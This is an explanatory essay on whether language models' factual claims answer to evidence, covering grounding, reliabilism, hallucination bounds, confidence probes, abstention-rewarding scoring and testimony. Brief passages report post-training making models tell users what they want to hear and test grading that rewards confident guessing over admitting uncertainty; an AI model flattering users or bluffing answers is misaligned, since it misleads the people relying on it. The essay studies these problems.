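# Epistemic grounding: whether a language model's claims answer to evidence

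## What it means for a claim to answer to evidence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to look up dates, doses, statutes and capitals, and most of the answers are phrased as plain statements of fact. Epistemic grounding is the connection between such a statement and the evidence or information that supports it ("epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge"). A statement can be true without this connection. Just as a student who guesses at random on a multiple-choice test will get some answers right, a model can produce a correct and meaningful sentence even when nothing that would count as a reason supports it.

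Philosophers have long asked how knowing something differs from happening to be right about it, and what responsibility a speaker takes on by stating something as fact. For language models, the first question is when a claim is reliable enough, or has a good enough basis, to count as knowledge. The second is when a model's claim counts as an assertion, for which someone is responsible.

### Reference and evidence

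When a chatbot writes "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou", we can ask two separate questions. One is whether "Ouagadougou", coming from a machine, refers to a city in West Africa or is only a string of letters that tends to follow certain other strings. The other is whether anything supports the claim. "The capital of Burkina Faso is Bobo-Dioulasso" names a real country and a real city just as well as the true sentence does, but no good evidence supports it. The number on a digital thermometer, by contrast, depends closely on the temperature of the room and is good evidence of it, though hardly anyone thinks the device means something by the number.

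How symbols come to refer to things in the world has its own literature. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner could look up symbol after symbol without ever connecting one to a thing. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply Harnad's question to language models, which compute with lists of numbers (vectors) rather than symbols. They argue that the internal states of some models do refer, because human-written text carries causal traces of the world and because later training favours states that help to produce good answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, holds that the problem remains unsolved. Neither position settles whether a model's claims answer to evidence, since even Coelho Mollo and Millière think that states which refer are probably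 not enough for knowledge.

The word "grounding" causes some confusion because it has several uses, and "The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, such as "Paris" to the city. Sensorimotor grounding ties a concept such as "football" to representations of sights, sounds and kicking movements. Relational grounding links words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male". Communicative grounding is how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. Epistemic grounding, in the paper's narrow sense, is the relation between linguistic expressions and information in a knowledge base, a store of facts that a program can consult.

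Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of epistemic grounding is MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched a store of medical rules and facts to suggest diagnoses of blood infections. They suggest that a current language model may have epistemic grounding in two ways. Engineers can attach an external database from which the model retrieves information. The model's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may also work somewhat like a knowledge base, since models answer many factual questions with no database attached. Coelho Mollo and Millière set this kind of grounding aside because it cannot explain how words come to have referents, and Cojocariu agrees that it cannot.

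For questions about evidence the narrow sense is the right place to start, but it is too narrow. An expression can stand in a relation to stored information that is false, or that is true and has no bearing on the claim. *InteGround* (2025), a paper on checking claims against retrieved text, comes closer. It takes a knowledge base K, a set of propositions that do not contradict one another, and a hypothesis φ. To ground φ is to find a subset Σ of K for which

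Σ ⊨ φ or Σ ⊨ ¬φ,

that is, a set of premises from which either the hypothesis or its denial follows. If K yields neither, it leaves the matter open. Suppose K contains the propositions that Burkina Faso is the country once named Upper Volta, that Ouagadougou was the capital of Upper Volta, and that the capital stayed the same when the name changed. No single one of these settles where the capital of Burkina Faso is, but together they entail that it is Ouagadougou.

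Most evidence supports a claim without entailing it, as a blood test supports a diagnosis. A database entry supports a claim only as far as the database is reliable. The definition also concerns the premises one could find for a claim, regardless of where the claim came from. The wider sense of epistemic grounding given at the outset includes evidence that only makes a claim likely, along with calculations and proofs as well as documents. It also lets us ask whether a claim came from the evidence or merely agrees with it.

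### How a model produces a claim

What could support a model's claim depends on how the claim comes about. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example of a text that begins "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability of coming next and "banana" a low one. Software then picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The pick normally involves chance (hence "sampling"), so the same question can get different answers. If a model gave the correct city, Ouagadougou, a probability of 97 per cent and Bobo-Dioulasso 2 per cent, and the software sampled at exactly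 those odds, about one user in fifty would read "Bobo-Dioulasso", in the same flat tone as the correct answer.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the resulting model as good at continuing text plausibly but bad at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example prompts with suitable responses, and then use people's rankings of its answers to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

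Neither pretraining nor post-training selects directly for truth. Pretraining favours whatever people wrote, correct or not. Post-training can favour accuracy where raters can judge it, but Herrmann and Levinstein say it makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps give the model more text to work from and help with hard problems, but they add no outside information.

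When a user asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and the model has no document or tool to consult, it answers from memory. Any support for the claim must then lie in the model's weights. A model memorises some passages word for word, but it usually can't go back to the text where it learned a fact.

In retrieval, a search program fetches documents and places them before the question in the model's input, so that the model computes its probabilities from both. The user can inspect these documents too. But the model's weights still affect the answer, so a correct answer next to a correct page does not show whether the page made any difference. Tools go further than retrieval because they can supply information that no one had written down before. For example, if the model writes code to multiply two twelve-digit numbers and a computer runs it, the resulting product has probably never appeared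 in any training text. The model then continues predicting tokens with the result as part of its input.

When a system combines a model with search, external memory and code execution, it is not obvious whether the content of its answers belongs to the base model or to the temporary state of the whole system. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question in a Brains Blog post written after their paper was published. The same question applies to evidence. If a search engine found the page and an interpreter did the sum, the whole system might have good grounds for a claim even though the model alone does not.

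### Right by luck

A quiz contestant who correctly guesses "Ouagadougou" says something true without knowing it. Philosophers traditionally excluded such guesses by defining knowledge as justified true belief, meaning a true belief held for a good reason. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known example. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but there is also a sheep in the field, hidden from his view. John's belief is true, and what he saw justifies it, but he is right only by luck.

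A chatbot with a search tool can end up in John's position. Suppose a user asks who a country's health minister is, and the chatbot retrieves a normally dependable government page that hasn't been updated since the minister left office last year. Yesterday the president reappointed the same person. The page supports the chatbot's answer, but the answer is correct only by coincidence, because the page is out of date. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would still mark this one right.

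According to Fierro and colleagues, researchers usually test what a model knows by having it complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", and they credit it with knowing the fact if it adds "Berlin". But a model that passes this test may still answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Its first answer therefore seems to be a learned response to particular wording.

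A survey asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists, whether language models know anything. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes; of the computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes. Models have improved enormously since then, but better performance would probably not have closed the gap, because the two groups also disagreed about whether models could know things in theory. Of the computer scientists, 55 per cent said they could, compared with 24 per cent of the philosophers. The groups also favoured somewhat different definitions of knowledge.

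### Reliability, reasons and rules for speaking

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified, or that a true belief is knowledge, if the process that produced it usually yields truths. Good eyesight in daylight is such a process, while reading tea leaves is not. The person doesn't have to be able to say why the process works, or even know that it does. Small children and animals can therefore have justified beliefs and knowledge on this view, and possibly machines can too. Critics object that the standard is too weak and that it is unclear which process should count.

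A reasons-based account is stricter, because it requires a person to hold a belief for good reasons in order to know it or claim it properly. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence of guilt, for example, yet believe the defendant is guilty purely out of dislike. The juror has good reasons for the belief but doesn't hold it for those reasons. Philosophers call the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation, and they disagree about what it consists in.

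The assertion-norm account treats assertion, the act of claiming that something is so, as governed by a rule to which others can hold the speaker. The best-known candidate is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, under which one should not say what one does not know to be true. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, notes that important epistemologists have endorsed this norm, that it remains controversial, and that everyone in the dispute allows exceptions, such as when a life is at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, some rival proposals let the standard vary with context, requiring knowledge in some settings and only justified belief in others.

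If the model produces the sentence about Ouagadougou from memory, a reliabilist will ask how often the model is right when it answers this way. Capitals of countries appear in many texts, nearly all of which agree, so the success rate should be very high, and the sentence is a strong candidate for knowledge. The case is weaker if the reliabilist defines the process as "answering factual questions from memory", since that includes obscure questions on which the model does much worse.

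The same answer is harder to classify on a reasons-based account. Texts that named Ouagadougou as the capital shaped the weights that produced the answer, so there is a causal path from good sources to the claim, but it is disputed whether such a path amounts to holding the claim for a reason. Retrieval offers a clearer candidate for such a reason. If the model has an encyclopedia page in its input, one can replace "Ouagadougou" on the page with another name and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on the page. Otherwise it did not, at least on that occasion.

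Asking a model for its reasons does not settle whether its claim answers to evidence. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, to explain step by step why platypuses are mammals. The model listed features that platypuses share with other mammals, and under a definition of knowledge as justified true belief, they credited it with knowing the fact. But the model had also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, so it did not know the fact under a stricter definition, which requires a belief to fit with everything else the system believes. The contradiction is perhaps less serious than it looks, since many people would say that mammals do not lay eggs and mean only that mammals generally do not. The model also produced its explanation on request, and nothing in the test connects that explanation to whatever led to the original answer.

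The assertion-norm account applies to a model's output only if that output is an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) distinguishes surface properties, by which people recognise assertions, from deep properties, which make them assertions. "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" is in the indicative mood, which is a surface property, whoever or whatever produces it. Some philosophers take the deep property to be an intention towards the hearer, and others a commitment that changes the relation between speaker and hearer. It is doubtful whether a model can have such an intention or make such a commitment. If the model does assert the sentence, the knowledge norm requires it to know where the capital is, which again raises the questions of reliability and reasons. If it does not, the sentence is either nobody's assertion or someone else's, such as that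 of the company that runs the chatbot.

### What it takes for a model to believe something

Reliabilists and defenders of reasons both talk about beliefs, and it is not obvious that a language model has any. The view that it has none is a form of eliminativism, which Millière and Buckner describe as the default sceptical view. On this view, ascribing beliefs to a model is a category error that comes from seeing a machine as a person. A milder version allows talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. By contrast, some philosophers hold that if beliefs best explain a model's coherent and goal-directed conversation, we may ascribe them without looking inside the machine.

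The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022, as sceptics commonly do, that a bare language model only predicts sequences and so does not "really" know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply defeats the argument from prediction but leaves open whether any particular model tracks the truth.

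Some researchers propose examining a model's internal computations to learn what it treats as true. Offering a person a bet can show what the person really thinks, but this doesn't work on a model, which cannot collect winnings. Researchers can, however, see every number in a model's computations. They often use a probe, a small separate program that receives part of the model's internal state, but not the sentence that produced it, and tries to determine whether the model treats that sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for saying that a probe has found something like a belief, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

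The *accuracy* condition requires the readings to be mostly correct on questions we would expect the model to get right. A probe can easily satisfy it by accident. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that did well on simple statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth.

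*Coherence* requires the readings to be at least nearly consistent with one another and to hold up under rephrasing. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. *Uniformity* requires that one way of reading the internal state work for many subjects, such as cities and numbers. There is weak evidence that models don't meet this condition. Another team found that a model seemed to encode truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider uniformity partly a practical condition that better instruments may make easier to meet.

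The last condition, *use*, requires that the model draw on the representation to produce its answer. To test this, researchers can ask the model whether the sentence "Paris is in France" is true, alter the internal state that seems to mark it as true, and see whether the answer gets worse. If it does so systematically, the model was probably relying on that state.

A model's belief, in this sense, is an internal state that tracks truth fairly well, is consistent with other such states and guides what the model produces. Having such a belief doesn't imply that the model is conscious or that it has good grounds for the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, but chose accuracy instead because reasonableness is much harder to test and explains less of a model's success. So a state could satisfy all four conditions and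 still be right about a particular fact by luck, as John was about the sheep.

They are also open to the possibility that no state in current models qualifies as a belief, in which case they think talk of belief would not be very useful. The reasons-based account would then fail, because the model would not hold any claim for a reason. A reliabilist could still rate a model's answers like a thermometer's readings, but any knowledge would belong to the person reading them. The rules of assertion would still apply to people, including those who publish the model's sentences.

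## When a birthday recalled from memory counts as knowledge

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

If a fourth attempt had produced the right date, the answer would have been true, but hardly anyone would say that the model knew it. Einstein's birthday seems different, because models rarely get it wrong. A harder case is a correct answer about a date that appeared once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary. Reliabilism ties knowledge to how often a process yields truths, so we should be able to use it to decide which of these cases count as knowledge.

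### Why a base model makes up dates

Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for plausible falsehoods like the three dates. Kalai and colleagues explain them with a mathematical argument about base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. They assume the training text contains no false statements, so the argument does not depend on models repeating people's mistakes.

The argument compares producing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a test that contains valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and an equal number of errors picked at random. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and otherwise to label it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove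 that

e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where e is how often the model produces errors when it generates text, m is how often it mislabels statements in the test, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures poor calibration. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. If δ is small too, the model produces errors at roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels statements, or more.

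The 2 comes from considering both the errors that the model rates too highly and the valid statements that it rates too low. Each of these errors makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. For the valid statements, the factor follows from calibration. In a calibrated model, the low-rated statements have the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones account for only part of that total, because there are few of them and the model gives each so little probability, so the rest goes to errors.

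The formula works well for a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Suppose the model has learned to answer with a date but not to favour any, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability is just below it. The model therefore labels everything in the test an error, including the valid half, and m is 1/2. The formula gives e ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which matches the error rate expected from picking a date at random.

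Training text does contain many birthdays, of course, so the next step is to estimate how many it lacks. Alan Turing devised a method for problems of this kind. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. The singleton rate, s, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With N examples, and birthdays that always have the same format, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

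e ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then the singleton rate s is 0.20. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could keep its errors to about 20.1 per cent, so the lower bound is close to what is achievable. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the lower bound drops to 7.7 per cent.

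A model may correctly recall a date that it saw in a single obituary. Singletons, the facts seen only once in training, provide an estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. The unavoidable errors concern those unseen facts, not the singletons themselves.

The floor depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, with no pattern that helps predict one from the others, and there must be only one way to write each. Each subject must come up in questions as often as it does in the training text. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated, here in a fairly weak sense. The total probability it gives to the statements it rates above the threshold should match how often those statements occur in real text, just as a forecaster's average prediction of rain should match how often it rains. Pretraining pushes the gap between the two, δ, towards zero, because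 if those probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve the model's predictions.

A model can therefore get below the theorem's minimum error rate by imitating text less closely. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is useless and badly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. The theorem explains why a base model makes up birthdays, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has to make them up.

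Frequent mention does not guarantee reliability either. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that books and articles usually appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other people's references. One would expect few singletons among them, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such details less well than a database.

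What the floor means also depends on what counts as "valid." *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala did not define truth separately from the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that was not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that everything in the training text is valid. The floor therefore indicates how often a model departs from good text, and it would be a weaker guide to truth if the text were bad.

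### Three birthdays

Reliabilists have long compared believers to instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" shifted attention to the process that produces a belief. A number of philosophers later saw the paper as a turning point, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Reliabilist Epistemology*.

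Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global reliability, a process's record across all or many of its uses. Other theories concern local reliability, which depends on what would have happened in situations close to the actual one. One local condition is sensitivity, which Robert Nozick made famous. A claim is sensitive if the speaker would not make it if it were false. Another condition, safety, is met when the speaker could not easily have made the claim in the same way and been wrong.

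If a language model can know anything from memory, it knows that Einstein was born on 14 March. Its training data will have included that date thousands of times, and it is very accurate on such dates. Its answer is sensitive, because if Einstein had been born on 15 March, the texts would have given that date and so would the model. The answer is also safe, because a misprint in one biography or a slightly different wording of the question would not change it.

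It is less clear whether the date from the obituary counts as knowledge. The model's answer can be sensitive, because if the woman had been born a day later, the obituary would presumably have given the later date, and a model that had stored that date would repeat it. Its safety is more doubtful, because the newspaper could easily have misprinted the date and no other text would have corrected it. The random choice of tokens adds another risk. If the model gives the right date a probability of 60 per cent, four answers in ten will be wrong, and a user who gets the right one is lucky.

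A lucky guess fails every condition. Guessing gets a birthday right about once in 365 times, and the model would have given the same date whatever the true birthday was. Consistency doesn't help. A model that answers "1 January" for everyone it has no information about will give the same answer every time, and it will be right about a few people. But each of them could easily have been born on another day, and the model would still have answered "1 January".

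A claim can be safe without being sensitive. A model that answers safely can also safely claim "The answer about Einstein is not a mistake". This claim is not sensitive, because if the answer were a mistake, the model would still say it was not. If knowledge required sensitivity, one could know Einstein's birthday without being able to know that one's answer was right. This would be odd, which is one reason many philosophers prefer safety.

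### Which process produced the answer?

In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) says one advantage of reliabilism is that it sheds light on how justification is connected with truth, but also acknowledges that the theory has well-known problems. The date from the obituary raises one of them, the generality problem. To say how reliable a process is, we need to say which process it is, and every answer can be described as the product of many different processes.

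Suppose a chatbot correctly states from memory that a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born on 9 May, and someone has checked the chatbot on 10,000 factual questions. Each row of the table describes the process that produced the birthday answer more narrowly than the row above. The figures are invented, and a process counts as reliable if at least 90 per cent of its answers are right.

| Description of the process | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Reliable? |
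|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 10,000 | 9,400 | 94% | Yes |
| Recall of birthdays | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | No |
| Recall of obscure people's birthdays | 300 | 75 | 25% | No |
| Recall of obscure people's birthdays when three attempts agree | 60 | 56 | 93% | Yes |
| This one answer | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

The verdict changes twice across the rows, although nothing about the chatbot or the botanist changes. The last description is clearly too narrow, since it would make every true answer perfectly reliable, including lucky guesses. The first is too broad, because it gives the botanist's birthday the same standing as the capital of France. It is much harder to say which of the others is right. The same problem arises for human beliefs. PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The process that produced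 the belief can be described as vision, as vision in good conditions, or as vision in good conditions at that exact place and time. Conee and Feldman press the objection at length in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, and Olsson quotes their verdict that without a principled way to choose, the theory is "radically incomplete".

Some reliabilists reply that people usually agree on how to sort processes, and that the theory can use the descriptions they naturally choose, such as "she saw it" or "he remembered it". This may work for people, but there is no settled practice for language models, and "recall" is itself a word borrowed from human memory. Another approach is to restrict the theory to normal conditions. Christensen's *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism* examines Jarrett Leplin's version, which defines a reliable method as one that would not produce or sustain false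 beliefs in normal conditions. But then we would have to decide whether a question about an obscure botanist is normal for a chatbot, which is much the same problem.

A more promising reply is to look at the mechanism that produced the answer. If a model processes familiar and unfamiliar names differently, we have a reason to treat these as separate processes, whatever we would naturally call them. In the table, this would favour the fourth row over the first, if agreement between attempts reflects something in how the model computes its answer. Researchers can investigate this, but they will still have to decide how finely to divide the mechanisms they find.

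### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. In his example, Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. Norman believes that the US president is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, so simple reliabilism counts it as justified. BonJour considers it irrational, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

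A model that gives Einstein's birthday is in some ways like BonJour's clairvoyant Norman. Its process is reliable, but it cannot go back to the texts it learned from and may have no information about how often it has been right. If BonJour is right, even this answer is not justified.

Goldman's 1979 paper already contained a condition that may help. A belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. Norman could have reflected that people don't generally have clairvoyant powers, and this would have been a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. A model could likewise take into account that models often get obscure people's birthdays wrong. That would undermine its answer about the botanist but not its answer about Einstein, which seems right.

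Other reliabilists add requirements about where the process comes from. Virtue reliabilists require it to be one of the person's stable abilities, such as eyesight. Alvin Plantinga's proper function account, also covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that a faculty work as it was meant to and that its purpose be to produce true beliefs. A base model would probably fail this test because developers train it to predict text. Post-training that rewards correct answers might give it the right purpose. Still other reliabilists accept that Norman's belief is justified and deny that this is a problem.

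How much this matters depends on what knowledge means, and the specialists Fierro and colleagues surveyed in 2024 disagreed about that. The accounts in the survey included justified true belief, true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, and Williamson's view that knowledge is too basic to define in terms of belief.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) proposes a standard that Norman's case does not threaten. Budding argues that models can have tacit knowledge, the kind speakers have of grammatical rules they cannot state. The definition, from the philosopher Martin Davies, requires roughly that a single internal state cause every performance that draws on the same piece of knowledge. For the botanist, the state that produces the answer to "When was she born?" should also help to answer "Which botanist was born on 9 May?". In 2024 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found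 that models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A". A model might therefore answer reliably in one direction without having tacit knowledge of the birthday.

### Can a model tell what it knows?

Norman cannot tell when to trust his power, but models may be better off. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and others, which found that a model's internal activity and its answers to questions about its own answers help predict whether it is right. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a probability of 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. Its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

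In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found part of a possible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable things. Features that led the model to decline a question were active by default. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan's activated other features that suppressed the default ones, and the model answered. The invented name Michael Batkin did not activate these other features, and the model replied that it didn't know who he was. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

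This is better evidence than a model saying it is sure, because the answer changed when the researchers changed the internal state. But a familiar name is a poor guide to whether the model can correctly recall a particular fact about the person. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a made-up title and the wrong year. All three answers concerned computer science, so the models apparently had some information about Kalai. A mechanism that responds to names might not prevent such an answer.

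A model may have a good internal measure of its confidence without conveying it to the user. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, the user doesn't see its confidence and cannot tell which 15 are wrong. DeVilling blames post-training for rewarding confident answers.

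One can also measure a model's confidence from outside by asking it the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 per cent of all questions, while right answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Asking again is a rough test of safety because it shows whether the model could easily have given a different answer, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

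### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers might not adopt this method because of the seven-point loss. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way. Under this grading, a model that picks a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, slightly more than the zero it would get for "I don't know". Developers use test scores to choose between models, so they end up favouring those that guess.

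Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question how confident it should be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50 per cent a mistake costs 1 point, at 75 per cent it costs 3 and at 90 per cent it costs 9. In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated such thresholds to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models did decline more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at the two higher thresholds, so they would have done better to decline every question.

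Models have since improved at both recalling facts and declining to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, a model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. On the October 2026 version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

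The two models reach these scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, with 68 per cent right, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11 per cent of the questions it did not get right, which works out at about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong overall. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave wrong answers to just 4 per cent of the questions it did not get right. A model can also decline more often without knowing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this share of wrong answers had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

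For a reliabilist, these differences affect which answers count as knowledge. Of the questions each model answered in full, Fable 5.1 got about 76 per cent right and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93 per cent. If knowledge requires a process that is right nine times in ten, and the process is answering a hard question when the model does not decline, only Gemini's true answers qualify, even though Fable gave more of them. A model can therefore come to know a birthday it already gave correctly by learning to decline when it would otherwise guess.

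The choice of nine in ten is open to dispute, and it greatly affects how the two models compare. They score fairly close together when each mistake loses 1 point. If each mistake lost 9 points, the same answers would gain Gemini 4 Carbon about 17 points per 100 questions and lose Fable 5.1 about 130, though either model might decline to answer more often if the question stated the penalty.

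## Whether training text works as testimony

Nobody remembers being born, so people know their birthdays only from their parents and official records. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony, which means telling others that something is so. Most of what anyone knows about history, science and distant places comes from it. A language model that gives a botanist's birthday from memory also depends on other people's words. If the journalist who wrote her obituary knew the date, perhaps that knowledge passed to the model and then to the user, as family history passes from grandparents to grandchildren.

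Training text works as testimony only if the author puts something trustworthy into the text, training carries it into the model's weights, and the model's answer carries it to the user. Philosophers disagree about what testimony requires, and their disagreements affect each of these steps differently.

### From author to text

According to the transmission view, speakers can pass on only knowledge they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the view's appeal to a comparison with memory. The argument is that just as you cannot know something from memory if you never knew it before, you cannot learn it from a speaker who does not know it. On this view, nobody can learn the botanist's birthday from the obituary unless the journalist knew the date.

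Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is a creationist teacher, Stella, who has read the textbooks on evolution and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils still seem to learn it from her. If they do, testimony can give listeners knowledge that the speaker lacks. Many writers of training text are probably in Stella's position. A copywriter can correctly summarise what a drug is for without an opinion about the drug, and on Lackey's view readers can still learn from the summary if it is reliable.

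Training text also contains novels, jokes and private notes, which may not be testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) discusses Lackey's broad definition, under which communication is testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or others reasonably take it to do so. Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, can therefore count even if she did not mean anyone to read them. A spoof article about a politician's secret twin does not count, but pretraining teaches a model to predict both kinds of text.

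The assurance view is stricter. It holds that when a friend tells you the ice cream shop is open, the friend both supplies evidence and guarantees the claim to you, and this guarantee is part of what justifies your belief. On this view, the guarantee extends only to the intended audience, so a journalist may give one to a newspaper's readers, but hardly to a program that processes the page years later. The program is more like Evelyn, a character in another of Lackey's examples, who overhears the friend's remark. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, yet she seems to have just as much reason as you to think the shop is open. Critics conclude that the guarantee adds nothing to the justification. If they are right, it doesn't matter that authors never addressed a model.

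### From text to weights

A knowledgeable author is not enough to give a hearer knowledge if the hearer would believe anything. Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Quinn arguably still doesn't know it, because he would have believed Kevin even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. A model at the start of pretraining is even less selective than Quinn, since training adjusts its weights to make whatever text comes next more likely, whoever wrote it.

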